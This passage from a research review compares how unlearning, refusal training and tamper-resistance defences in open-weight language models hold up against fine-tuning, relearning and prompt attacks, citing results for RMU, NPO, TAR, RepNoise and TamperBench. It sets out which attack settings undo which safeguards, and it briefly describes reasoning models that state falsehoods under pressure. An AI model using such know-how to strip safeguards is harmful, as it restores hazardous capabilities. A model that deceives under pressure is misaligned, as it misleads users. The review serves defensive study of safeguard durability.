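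The gap also separates pruning from other methods much better than it ranks those other methods, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, RMU had a slightly higher average gap than gradient ascent or NPO in both model sizes, but models unlearned with RMU recovered the most when the attack used both the forget and retain sets.

Their attack experiments do not depend on the predictor, and they include a retrained reference model. The measure is extraction strength, which is near 1 if a model can reproduce almost a whole answer unaided and near 0 if it needs to see nearly all of the answer first. These results are for the smaller Llama, which had to forget a tenth of TOFU:

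| Attack data | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | Chen and colleagues' pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain set, one pass | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set, one pass | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Paraphrased forget set, one pass | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Both sets, one pass | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Both sets, five passes | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
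| Both sets, ten passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The RMU model withstood one pass over either set but not one pass over both. A pass over both sets is about ten times as much training as a pass over the forget set, so the amount of training probably contributed. It cannot fully explain the difference, because the retain set is nine tenths of the combined data and had almost no effect alone. Another RMU model in the same study, with the same forget set, did recover when trained on the retain set, rising from 0.056 to 0.291. Testing a single attack on a single model is therefore a poor way to judge how well a method resists relearning.

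The reference model also learned some of the answers over ten passes, because the attack data contained them. But every unlearned model ended far above it, including the pruned model, which had started at almost the same level as the reference. Pruning slowed relearning but did not remove all of the knowledge. It also lowered the model's score on a combined measure of retained abilities to 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the reference model.

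### When more change means more recovery

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how strongly a model's loss on a set of texts depends on each weight. For weight $i$, they averaged the squared gradient over the texts $x$ in a set $C$, a quantity known as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information:

$$\hat F_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2 .$$

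They then calculated the relative change in the values from before to after unlearning, across all the weights they measured. They did this for the forget set, for related text that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia.

They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Llama-3.1-8B with 12 methods and attacked 11 of the resulting models. The attack recovered more accuracy in models that unlearning had changed more on the forget set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about 3 per cent of such experiments. The correlation is with the size of the change on the forget set, not with how closely unlearning confined the change to that set.

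The correlation is partly arithmetic. Three methods hardly changed the model, so it forgot nothing and had nothing to recover. RMU changed it by 7.05 per cent on the forget set and only 0.24 per cent on general text, and the attack recovered 27 percentage points of accuracy. Gradient ascent and two other methods changed it by more than 11 per cent on general text. The attack recovered at most about one point from these models, because they had collapsed and could no longer do much. Ranking the models by recovery alone would have made the barely changed and the collapsed ones look the most robust.

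Xu and colleagues found that larger changes went with less recovery. The two results seem to conflict because the studies cover different parts of the same range. A model that changes very little loses nothing, one that changes more loses knowledge that a short fine-tune can restore, and one that changes far more breaks. Xu and colleagues compared models that had all lost most of their accuracy on the forget set, so they mainly compared recoverable models with broken ones. Ataee and Triantafillou included models that had barely changed, and at that end of the range recovery rises with the size of the change. Neither study found a strong change that left the rest of the model intact and resisted an attack using the forget set.

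### Whether the two accounts describe one mechanism

Studies of unlearning and of refusal training both describe a limited change that leaves the underlying knowledge in place, but they measure different things. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured output probabilities at successive positions in an answer. The unlearning studies measured activations or weights, usually averaged over whole texts. A change could be confined to the first few tokens, lie along dominant directions, or both. None of these six studies measured both unlearning and refusal training in one model, so any claim that the two work the same way depends on comparing results across different models, data and measures.

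There is some reason to expect unlearning and safety training to change models in overlapping ways. In Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiments, gradient ascent mostly suppressed the stock phrases before each name. This resembles a refusal, where changing the opening of an answer controls the rest. Xu and colleagues also observe that small changes near a model's output layer can greatly reduce accuracy while leaving earlier activations almost unchanged. After a single unlearning request, Yi-6B's activations had barely changed, and one pass over the forget set often brought accuracy close to its original level.

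Other methods work differently by design. RMU, for example, disturbs the activations on the question, before the answer begins, so supplying the first words of an answer would not obviously undo its effect. Refusals also seem to be a more superficial change than unlearning, since Yoon and colleagues found them easier to undo.

A direct test would train one copy of a model to refuse a set of questions and another copy to unlearn the answers. Researchers could then fine-tune both copies on the same data and track output probabilities at each token position and recovery along each principal component. If both copies lost their protection through the same changes, a defence that blocked those changes should help both. If the changes differed, a defence might protect the early tokens but leave unlearned knowledge just as easy to recover, or it might push unlearning into minor components but leave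 refusals as fragile as before.

Predicting how long an attack takes requires measuring how the loss responds to changes in the weights, as well as a good measure of activations. Rescaling the weights, as SpecDef does, can make fine-tuning fail while leaving the activations in most layers unchanged, so activation drift could be close to zero in a model that strongly resists ordinary fine-tuning.

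## Unlearned, refusal-trained and immunized models under the same attacks

Researchers usually test unlearning, refusal training and immunization in different ways. They tend to measure unlearning by counting correct answers about the removed material, but often measure immunization by rating how harmful a model's replies are, and the length of the attack varies between studies. A few groups have run the same attacks on different kinds of safeguard. Their results are direct evidence on whether unlearning protects a model better than refusal training does, and whether defences designed to withstand fine-tuning last longer than methods designed only to remove knowledge.

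### Unlearning and refusal training on the same subjects

The usual argument for unlearning hazardous knowledge is that refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a clever prompt or a short fine-tune can reach it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning does better than refusal training on three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was a public RMU model. They trained the second with NPO plus a retain term, and the third with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety training method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

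To keep the comparison fair, Łucki and colleagues trained the DPO model to refuse questions on the subjects the other models had unlearned, rather than harmful requests in general. GPT-4 wrote questions from WMDP's documents, and for each hazardous question the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the correct one. They then scored all the models on WMDP's biology questions by taking the option each model rated most probable, so even a model that would have refused to answer got a score. The original Zephyr scored 64.4 per cent.

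| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 general biology texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deletion of a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Before any attack, the refusal-trained model had the lowest score, although refusal training is not meant to remove knowledge. A multiple-choice score near chance is therefore very weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

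After fine-tuning on ten general biology texts, the RMU model regained 92 per cent of its lost accuracy, the refusal-trained DPO model 80 per cent and the NPO model 66 per cent. Refusal training fell between the two unlearning methods, so unlearning as a class had no advantage. Fine-tuning on a thousand such texts fully restored the accuracy of all three models. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training in this respect, though they see signs of deeper unlearning in the NPO model.

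NPO also did more damage than RMU. The NPO model scored 52.1 per cent on MMLU, the general academic test, compared with 57.1 for RMU and 58.1 for the original. But damage alone does not explain why the NPO model resisted better, because the DPO model had fallen further, to 49.7 per cent, and still recovered more of the hazardous knowledge. With only one model per method, the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from how strongly it was applied. Hu and colleagues found on TOFU that recovery fell as unlearning went on longer.

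The ten texts that Łucki and colleagues describe as unrelated to the removed knowledge came from WMDP's retain set for biology, so they contained no hazardous material but covered the same broad subject. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Dang and colleagues, who also restored knowledge with general biology texts and failed only with Wikipedia articles. If unlearning also made the models worse at general biology, that could explain why such texts restored the hazardous knowledge.

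The three models also differed internally. Łucki and colleagues used logit lens, a technique that converts the activations of an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word. At the best layer, it gave the correct answer 48.2 per cent of the time in the DPO model, 38.6 per cent in the NPO model and 31.8 per cent in the RMU model. Logit lens was least accurate on the RMU model, yet fine-tuning restored that model's answers most completely. Safeguards that suppress answers at different points in the network can evidently be about equally fragile. A developer who finds no trace of the answers in the activations still can't conclude that the model will resist fine-tuning.

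### Eight methods trained on one forget set

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods for removing WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five come from work on unlearning: gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, ELM and a projection method called PB&J. RepNoise and TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, come from work on immunization. Circuit breaking comes from work on resisting harmful prompts. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

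They summarized the quality of each unlearned model before any attack in one score. Let $a$ be its accuracy on WMDP biology and $u$ a weighted average of its results on three general tests, with $a_0$ and $u_0$ for the original model. The score is

$$S=\frac{(a_0-a)-(u_0-u)}{a_0-0.25}.$$

A model that has fallen to guessing on hazardous biology and lost nothing else scores 1, and the original model scores 0.

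Che and colleagues then ran eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing its activations, deleting weights, or fine-tuning it on biology papers or Wikipedia text. The results below are for the version of each method with the highest unlearning score. The last column gives a rating from 0 to 1 for the model's longer written answers before any attack.

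| Method | Unlearning score | Accuracy before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
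| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering restored at least 30 percentage points of accuracy in every model that could still write well. In six of the eight models, a single update on 64 general biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. RepNoise did no better than the unlearning methods, although it was designed to withstand fine-tuning.

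Che and colleagues report that all their fine-tuning runs stayed within 16 updates, but their list of settings includes four runs of 25 or 50 updates, so 16 is not a reliable limit for every result. This discrepancy does not affect the recovery seen after a single update.

Only TAR resisted, and Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable because the model could barely write. However, the gradient-difference model wrote just as badly and still recovered to 67 per cent, so TAR's resistance to these short attacks probably has some cause beyond general damage.

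The study also covered nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other developers had released, eight with refusal training and one without refusals. The fine-tuning attacks on these models used 16 to 64 examples and 2 to 16 updates. All the safety-trained models were vulnerable. But Che and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests in these models and knowledge of biology in the unlearned ones, so their results don't establish which kind of safeguard is easier to undo.

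### How well one attack predicts another

Che and colleagues also checked whether a model that resists one attack tends to resist the others. They recorded how much each of eleven attacks raised the accuracy of each of 65 models, then applied principal component analysis, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Three components accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. If every attack had exploited a separate weakness, the analysis would have needed many more components. Che and colleagues suggest that the attacks work through related mechanisms.

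Most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are not independent, and the pattern may be less general than it looks. For the refusal-trained models, three components accounted for 96 per cent, but this is much less impressive because differences among nine models can never need more than eight components.

The success of one input attack closely predicted the success of others, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97, but it predicted the effect of fine-tuning on biology papers much less well. Against circuit breaking, for example, the best input attack raised accuracy by 2 points and the best tampering attack raised it by 40. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved more like the input attacks. This may be because its effect depends on how superficially a method suppresses the knowledge, but Che and colleagues did not test that explanation.

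The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also tried its own prompt attack, which the models' defenders had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might extract. However, how much tampering raised a model's WMDP score did little to predict its results on the Institute's own test of hazardous biology.

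The estimate also assumes that fine-tuning works. SpecDef, for example, makes ordinary fine-tuning fail but leaves the model's knowledge intact, so a failed fine-tune would not show what a prompt could extract. Earlier defences have a similar weakness in practice. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) defeated fine-tuning defences without any training because the knowledge from pretraining was still there. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning does not fully capture tamper resistance.

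### Updates needed to reach 60 per cent

Che and colleagues kept their attacks short and measured the final score. Rosati and colleagues let the attack run for up to 510 updates and measured recovery time, which makes it possible to calculate how much delay each safeguard adds. They repeated each attack three times at five learning rates and counted the updates until accuracy on WMDP biology passed 60 per cent. These are the averages at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with the difference from unprotected Llama in the last column:

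| Model | Starting accuracy | Updates to 60% | Extra updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 20 | – |
| ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 3 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 23 | 3 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 10 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 20 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 27.5% | 43 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 70 | 50 |
| Filtered pretraining data (*Deep Ignorance*) | 40.8% | Not reached after 510 | More than 490 |

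Apart from filtering, no safeguard increased the number of updates an attack needed by more than about 50. Anyone who can run 20 updates can also run 100, and in terms of the resistance condition, an attacker with a budget of 100 would on average have defeated every safeguard except filtering.

Rosati and colleagues appear to have checked accuracy every ten updates, so an average of 23 would mean that two runs finished at 20 and one at 30. When they measured the ELM model again in another experiment, it took 26 updates. ELM's apparent advantage over no protection is three updates, which is no larger than the difference between these two measurements.

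The table also shows no clear division between unlearning and immunization methods. RepNoise matched RMU, and TAR matched gradient difference, though the three gradient difference runs varied widely. NPO with sharpness-aware training, which aims to keep knowledge suppressed when the weights change slightly, withstood only three more updates than plain NPO.

TAR's average of 66 updates helps explain its good result in Che and colleagues' study, where the longest attack lasted 50 updates. The two studies used different copies of the model and perhaps different attack data, so the match is only suggestive. But both sets of results are consistent with a defence that delays recovery for several dozen updates and then fails.

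### Starting scores, learning rates and base models

The extra updates are only a rough measure of protection, partly because the models started from different scores. To pass 60 per cent, unprotected Llama had to gain 12 percentage points and the ELM model 40. Rosati and colleagues reply that every earlier method eventually reached the target, whatever its starting score. That supports their conclusion that the defences fail, but it doesn't make the speeds comparable.

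If the ELM model, once back at unprotected Llama's starting score of 48 per cent, learned at the same rate as Llama, it would have needed only about three of its 23 updates to regain the first 28 points and about 20 to gain the last 12. The counts are coarse, so the real split may differ, but such a jump would agree with the large gains that Che and colleagues saw after one update. Most of the measured recovery time may therefore have gone into raising the score above 48 per cent. The number of updates needed to return to that level would be a better measure of relearning.

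The learning rate matters even more. At the lowest rate, $10^{-6}$, the unprotected Llama model passed 60 per cent after 93 updates, while seven of the nine protected ones had not passed it after 510. A study that used only that rate could have reported seven successful defences. At higher rates, TAR lasted 96 more updates than the unprotected model at $5\times10^{-6}$, 46 more at $10^{-5}$ and 56 more at $3\times10^{-5}$.

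The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, can have a similar effect. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW for the main comparison. When they tried the Muon optimizer at the same nominal rate of $10^{-5}$, apparently on the same ELM model, accuracy was still only 29 per cent after 765 updates. This was because the rate was too low for Muon, not because the model had become safer. At five times that rate, accuracy passed 60 per cent after about 316 updates.

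The filtered model is the only protected model in the table that did not start from Llama. Rosati and colleagues report that even its unfiltered counterpart learns effectively only at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and above. They give no recovery time for that counterpart, so the difference of more than 490 updates combines the effects of filtering and of a different base model. The base model can matter a great deal. Unprotected GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, needed between 193 and 580 updates to reach a score of 60 per cent, depending on the learning rate.

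It is unclear how much of the delay comes from filtering. Compared with unfiltered models of the same design, filtered models showed little extra delay when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues trained them on test questions, but much more when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on scientific text.

Multiple-choice scoring adds further uncertainty, because a model can get most of the way to the 60 per cent target just by learning to pick the longest answer. Scores also vary between studies. Che and colleagues measured 70 per cent for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Rosati and colleagues measured 48.2 per cent for unprotected Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are closely related, so much of the difference probably comes from how each group asked or scored the questions.

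A model can also choose correct multiple-choice options without giving useful answers. When Łucki and colleagues added optimized text to the RMU model's prompt, it could again converse about WMDP questions, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The additions that raised its multiple-choice score most did not always restore coherent conversation. The recovery times above therefore measure how quickly an attacker can reach a certain test score, and getting usable help may take longer.

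### Changes of seed and setting

Results for a defence can change even when the model, the data and the learning rate stay the same. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used several case studies to caution against relying too much on current defences of this kind. This matters beyond research because policymakers are looking for ways to hold developers liable for the misuse of their models, and a developer might cite such a defence as a reasonable precaution.

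*Representation Noising* (2024) reports in an appendix that its defence, RepNoise, was sensitive to the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. At the same learning rate, the defence withstood three passes through the attack data with a seed of 17 but failed within one pass with a seed of 7. The paper used a seed of 42 for all its main results and left out averages over several seeds because of this sensitivity. The defence also failed when the attack used a higher learning rate than those in the main comparison.

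*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to prove robust in the demanding tests its developers ran. Łucki and colleagues described the same method as preventing some fine-tuning attacks and having no effect on others. Both descriptions can be true, because TAR could withstand the attacks its developers chose and still fail against others.

An attacker can try many settings and keep the best result. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that someone could afford to try, the relevant quantity is the shortest recovery time among them,

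$$\tau_{\min}(\theta_0)=\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\tau_A(\theta_0),$$

where each $A$ includes a dataset, an optimizer, a learning rate and a seed. An average over seeds can be much longer than this. For gradient difference at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, Rosati and colleagues report an average of 223 updates with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that finished after about 80 updates and one that reached the limit of 510. An attacker would discard the slow run and keep one of the others.

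An attacker who tries 40 settings has to do 40 runs, so the total number of updates is higher than $\tau_{\min}$. With recovery times of a few dozen updates, the search is still short, but it could become a real obstacle if each run took tens of thousands.

### A common benchmark for tampering

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built this kind of search into a shared benchmark, *TamperBench*. They note that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, whereas independent tests support resistance to only several hundred. For each combination of model and attack, their software tries 40 settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful.

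The search discards any setting that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, it can produce models that agree to harmful requests but can no longer help with them. For example, one search without the limit cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59 to 18 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Some attacks fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, some fine-tuned them on harmless ones, and one disturbed their internal representations. They rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. At least one attack raised each model's score above 0.74. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests with fewer settings, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised a 32-billion-weight model's score to 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight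 model's to 0.93.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. Most of the defences made little difference. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

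The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so a successful attack on the TAR model has to preserve only the little ability it had left. With its score of 0.76, the attacked TAR model could therefore probably give less practical help than a model with the same score that had kept its abilities.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. On two of the base models, four defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one base model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet average harmfulness under attack was still at least 0.70.

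Some of the defences worked against a much weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 updates and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, then tuned two of the defences against that attack. On Qwen3-8B, the defence Booster lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of either defence kept harmfulness below 0.82. Several of the original developers designed their defences for weaker attackers, such as customers of a fine-tuning service whose data includes a few harmful examples. The defences may be useful in those cases, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use as much harmful data as they like.

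The benchmark's software can test models that lack hazardous knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues evaluated only defences that make a model refuse. Nobody has yet tested unlearned or filtered models with the same search over settings. The closest comparison comes from TAR, which different groups have applied to hazardous biology and to refusals. In both uses, it slowed or weakened the attack more than most other defences did, but the resulting model had lost much of its general ability.

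## Defences built for one problem and tested on the other

If robust unlearning and immunization are the same problem, a defence that works against harmful fine-tuning should also work against relearning, and vice versa. Few researchers have tested this directly. TAR's developers applied it to both hazardous knowledge and refusals, and Nguyen and colleagues tested their method, BECON, against both harmful fine-tuning and relearning. For other defences, the evidence comes from comparing separate studies or training objectives, some of which penalize the same quantity.

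### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard resembles RMU. It pushes the activations that hazardous text produces in every layer toward random vectors, with a different vector for each token. For refusals, the safeguard is the existing refusal training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

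The main stage of TAR uses an inner and an outer loop, as Henderson and colleagues had done. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At several points along this run, the outer loop computes a loss that is high if the safeguard has failed. It then applies the gradient of that loss to the weights from before the attack, treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. This shortcut avoids differentiating through all 64 steps. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, the objective is

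$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

The second term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ differs between the two uses. For hazardous knowledge, it rewards the attacked model for high entropy on hazardous text, which means spreading its probability almost evenly over all possible next tokens. Henderson and colleagues had instead maximized the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the loss exploded in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in later ones. Maximizing entropy kept the loss high throughout.

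For refusals, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the DPO loss on pairs of refusals and harmful answers. It is meant to make the attacked model still prefer the refusal after training on the harmful answer, even if the attacker's loss falls. The knowledge version is meant to stop the model from learning the attacker's text at all.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge version with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology and 24 each on chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP, with general knowledge measured on unrelated MMLU subjects:

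| Subject | Undefended | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, undefended and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

The refusal version of TAR was much less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks and then measured the success rate of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round refusals. The average success rate was 72.5 per cent for the ordinary refusal-trained model and 63.9 per cent for TAR (the paper's running text gives 61.7). With TAR, the model's score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

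The same procedure blocked most of the recovery of hazardous knowledge but reduced successful jailbreaks by only about an eighth. The refusal version was trained for 100 outer steps instead of 750, with a much smaller weight on the tamper-resistance loss, which may explain part of the difference. The two measures are also not equivalent. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a defence that protects unlearning well will automatically protect refusals well.

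More direct evidence comes from an experiment that removed each stage of TAR in turn. With the first safeguard alone, biology accuracy was 27.3 per cent before the attacks and 61.6 per cent after them. With the simulated attacks alone, it was 47.3 per cent before and 35.5 per cent after. Different stages were therefore largely responsible for hiding the knowledge and for resisting fine-tuning. The model trained with only the simulated attacks still had much of the knowledge in usable form, and someone seeking it would have got more accurate answers without fine-tuning the model.

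Fine-tuning lowers that model's score because attacks on TAR models tend to damage their overall performance. When accuracy on hazardous questions stayed low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for keeping the model useful. But they acknowledge that an innocent user whose data happens to include forget-set material would also get a poor model.

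They tested trainability on economics texts. Fine-tuning raised the biology-protected model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. The chemistry-protected model gave similar results. This shows that a TAR model can learn something harmless without losing its protection. However, the trainability condition requires it to learn about as quickly as the original model, which they did not fine-tune on the same texts. TAR had also lowered the biology model's general knowledge by 12.6 points, so some of the economics gain may be knowledge recovered rather than newly learned.

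How well TAR generalized depended on which attacks the defender had simulated. An earlier version was not trained against one kind of two-stage attack, and such attacks raised its biology accuracy to 58.7 per cent. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of the attack to the inner loop, accuracy after these attacks was 29.7 per cent. They regard this as evidence that a developer can patch weaknesses one at a time, but an attacker needs only one that the developer missed. They also found a bug in their code that had made the test attacks reuse data orderings from training. After they fixed it, resistance held for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the data ordering. Other groups have measured much shorter delays.

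Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, used TAR's inner loop to protect the unlearning of a behaviour in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. These models sometimes affirm a falsehood when a system prompt or a user pressures them to. Each item in the forget set pairs a question asked under pressure with the same question asked neutrally, and they kept only items the model answered falsely under pressure but truthfully otherwise. The model has to keep the fact and lose only the tendency to misstate it, so the task is closer to refusal training than to removing hazardous knowledge.

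Their main method reduced deception on new questions from between 50 and 67 per cent to at most 2.5 per cent. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples could restore most of that deception. The same kind of training was far less effective at making the models deceive on questions where they originally had not. This comparison stands in for one with a model that never learned the material, and it implies that unlearning left much of the old tendency in place.

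Adding simulated 16-step attacks to a simpler version of the training made the model withstand the ten-step attack. This is a weak test because the attack is shorter than the ones used in training. Each training step took ten times as much computation, and the hardened model made less use of legitimate information in its system prompt, such as instructions about format or secrets to keep. In terms of the immunization conditions, the change improved resistance but reduced stability. Tang and Khanna judge an unlearned model by forgetting, retention and survival of an attack, but not by trainability.

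### Turning harmful text into noise

RepNoise was designed for immunization, but its loss looks like an unlearning objective. *Representation Noising* writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\mathrm{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ascent}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and the last is the ordinary loss on harmful answers, which training tries to raise. Together they amount to gradient difference. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. RMU similarly pushes activations toward one fixed vector at one chosen layer, whereas RepNoise pushes them toward a whole distribution at every layer.

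The RepNoise paper argues that training is less likely to reach harmful weights within a given number of steps if the model's activations reveal little about the harmful text it is reading. It derives this from a simplified formula for the probability of moving between two sets of weights, and it measures what the activations reveal as the mutual information between the text and its activations. Deeb and Roger define unlearning using a different quantity, the mutual information between the weights and an answer. The two can differ because a model could turn a hazardous question into noise in its early layers while later layers still held everything needed to answer it.

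To test resistance, RepNoise's developers fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful BeaverTails answers and scored the results from 0 to 1 with a harmfulness classifier. These are the scores at the middle of their three learning rates:

| Model | Before attack | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
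| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Randomly initialized | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Without its noise term (second row), RepNoise gave almost no protection against the larger attack, so the noise term accounts for most of the resistance in this test. The full method also kept toxicity scores at or below 0.07 after attacks with 351 toxic examples, compared with up to 0.74 for the undefended model.

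The result for the randomly initialized network is the most informative one for comparing immunization with unlearning. The network contained no information about harmful answers, yet after 10,000 examples it imitated such answers well enough to score higher than the undefended model. If RepNoise worked only by removing information, it could not do better than a network that had none. RepNoise did much better, so it must also make the model harder to train on this kind of text.

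*Representation Noising* reports that models defended with its method, RepNoise, can still be trained on harmless tasks, and that the defence generalizes to kinds of harm left out of its training if they come from the same distribution as the attack data. But when Che and colleagues tested RepNoise on hazardous knowledge, it withstood tampering no better than ordinary unlearning methods.

The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* treats RepNoise and Vaccine as complementary. In its account, Vaccine limits how much fine-tuning shifts activations, and RepNoise removes the structure that the shift relies on. The survey also suggests that defences of this type may share a weakness against attackers who adapt to them or use mostly harmful data.

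### Protecting the surrounding weights

A short fine-tune moves the weights only a little. One way to resist it is therefore to make sure that the safeguard survives every small change to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization, a general training technique, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, and Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning. Let $\ell_f$ be an unlearning loss on the forget set, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ the loss on the retain set. The objective has the form

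$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Each update first finds the change $\delta$ to the weights, no longer than $\rho$, that does most to undo the forgetting. This change represents a relearning attack. The update then computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights.

Vaccine, which Huang, Hu and Liu published in 2024, has the same min–max form but protects refusals and disturbs activations instead of weights. With $h$ for the activations in the model's layers and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ for the loss on safe responses to harmful requests, its objective is

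$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta;\,h+\epsilon).$$

The model learns to keep refusing even if its activations shift somewhat, as they would during harmful fine-tuning.

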